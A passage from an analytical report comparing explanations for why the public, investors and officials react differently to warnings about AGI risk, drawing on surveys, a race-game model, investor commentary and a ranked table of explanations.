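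Hawley's fear of a world run by a few corporations fits this explanation, as does the lack of confidence in AI companies that Pew found. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* provides some evidence that trusting or distrusting a country affects support for military AI. Support was higher among Americans and Britons who trusted the United States, and among Europeans who distrusted Russia. But these are correlations, and the survey covered military uses of AI that already exist or soon could, not AGI.

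Trust doesn't explain why experts expect more good from AI than the public does, because both groups had similarly little confidence in AI companies. Trust in the owner also wouldn't matter if nobody could control a superintelligence. Researchers could separate distrust of the owner from fear of losing control by describing the same AGI to everyone and varying only whether a company, the respondent's own government or an international body controlled it.

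### Measures that cannot be compared

Part of the difference may arise because the public's views are measured by surveys, while investors' views are inferred from prices. Even two survey results can be hard to compare, because question wording can greatly affect the answers. Prices are harder still to interpret, since interest rates could rise either because investors expect AGI to bring rapid growth or because they expect it to bring catastrophe.

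Differences in how each group's views were measured exaggerate the split but don't account for all of it. When Pew asked experts and the public the same questions, the two groups wanted regulation about equally, but the experts were still far more hopeful about AI. Trump also gave a plain answer about extinction that most of his own voters would not have given.

### Disagreement within each audience

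A good explanation should help to show why each audience is itself divided. Professional habits don't explain this well, because if they were decisive, people who work on security would mostly agree. In the papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned, Kreps and colleagues disagreed about whether the greatest danger lay in the uncertain period before AGI or in a fast race to build it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

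The race game explains such disagreement better. Suppose two officials both accept the scores in the table that includes the shared danger. One thinks there is an 80% chance that China would hold back if America did, and the other thinks 50%. The threshold is two-thirds, so the first should want an agreement and the second should want to race, even though they fear AI equally. Two officials who agreed about China could also disagree about racing if one feared losing control more. Surveying officials on both China's likely restraint and the danger of losing control would show which disagreement matters more.

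Investors can disagree because they expect different profits, whatever they believe about extinction. They also disagree about how the warning affects the business. After Anthropic published its prospectus, Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research told The Straits Times that investors might demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run by showing that managers understood the risks. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at almost exactly its offer price but wanted a much larger discount because of the founders' control. None of these comments addressed whether the company should exist.

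Among the public, trust and attitudes to force seem to explain the difference better than a general fear of AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, people who saw benefits in AI were the most supportive of its military uses, and people with hawkish views were also more supportive, whatever they thought of AI. In every country surveyed, support was lowest for weapons that kill without human control, so even supporters of military AI may resist giving up control. Distrust of the president may account for some of the rise in liberals' worry about AI since 2023, but conservatives' worry hardly changed, and it should have fallen if trust in him were the main influence.

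### Ranking the explanations

The order below reflects how well each explanation fits evidence about AI, and how much of the split it can cover.

| Rank | Explanation | Support | Main test still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different decisions | Strong in theory for small investors, and consistent with September's trading | Whether the same people fear AI and buy it |
| 2 | Incomparable measures | Strong, but only for part of the split | The public's questions put to investors and officials |
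| 3 | Rivalry | Good for officials' stated reasons | Whether more trust in China's restraint changes their choice |
| 4 | Trust in the controller | Moderate, from correlations | The same AGI described with different owners |
| 5 | Dread | Strong for other dangers, mixed for AI | Ratings of AGI's qualities by all three audiences |
| 6 | Selection | Sound theory, little evidence about fear | Whether those who buy AI shares fear catastrophe less |
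| 7 | Professional habits | Mostly anecdotes | One scenario with and without a human enemy |
| 8 | Tailored messages | Clear evidence of tailoring, little of any effect | Each audience given another audience's message |

The explanation that the groups face different decisions ranks first because it needs the fewest assumptions about people. It doesn't require investors to be reckless or the public to be confused. But it does little to explain the response of officials, who can change the danger itself, and rivalry explains their response better. The second and third explanations rank close together, and one good survey of officials could reverse their order.

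The idea that the warnings themselves set off a rush to build AGI is a weaker explanation of how whole audiences behave than any of the other eight. It fits a few founders well, above all Altman, who treated the danger as a reason to compete with Google. A few founders can matter a lot if they start the leading laboratories, but their reasoning shows little about the millions of people who later bought shares, voted or advised a government.
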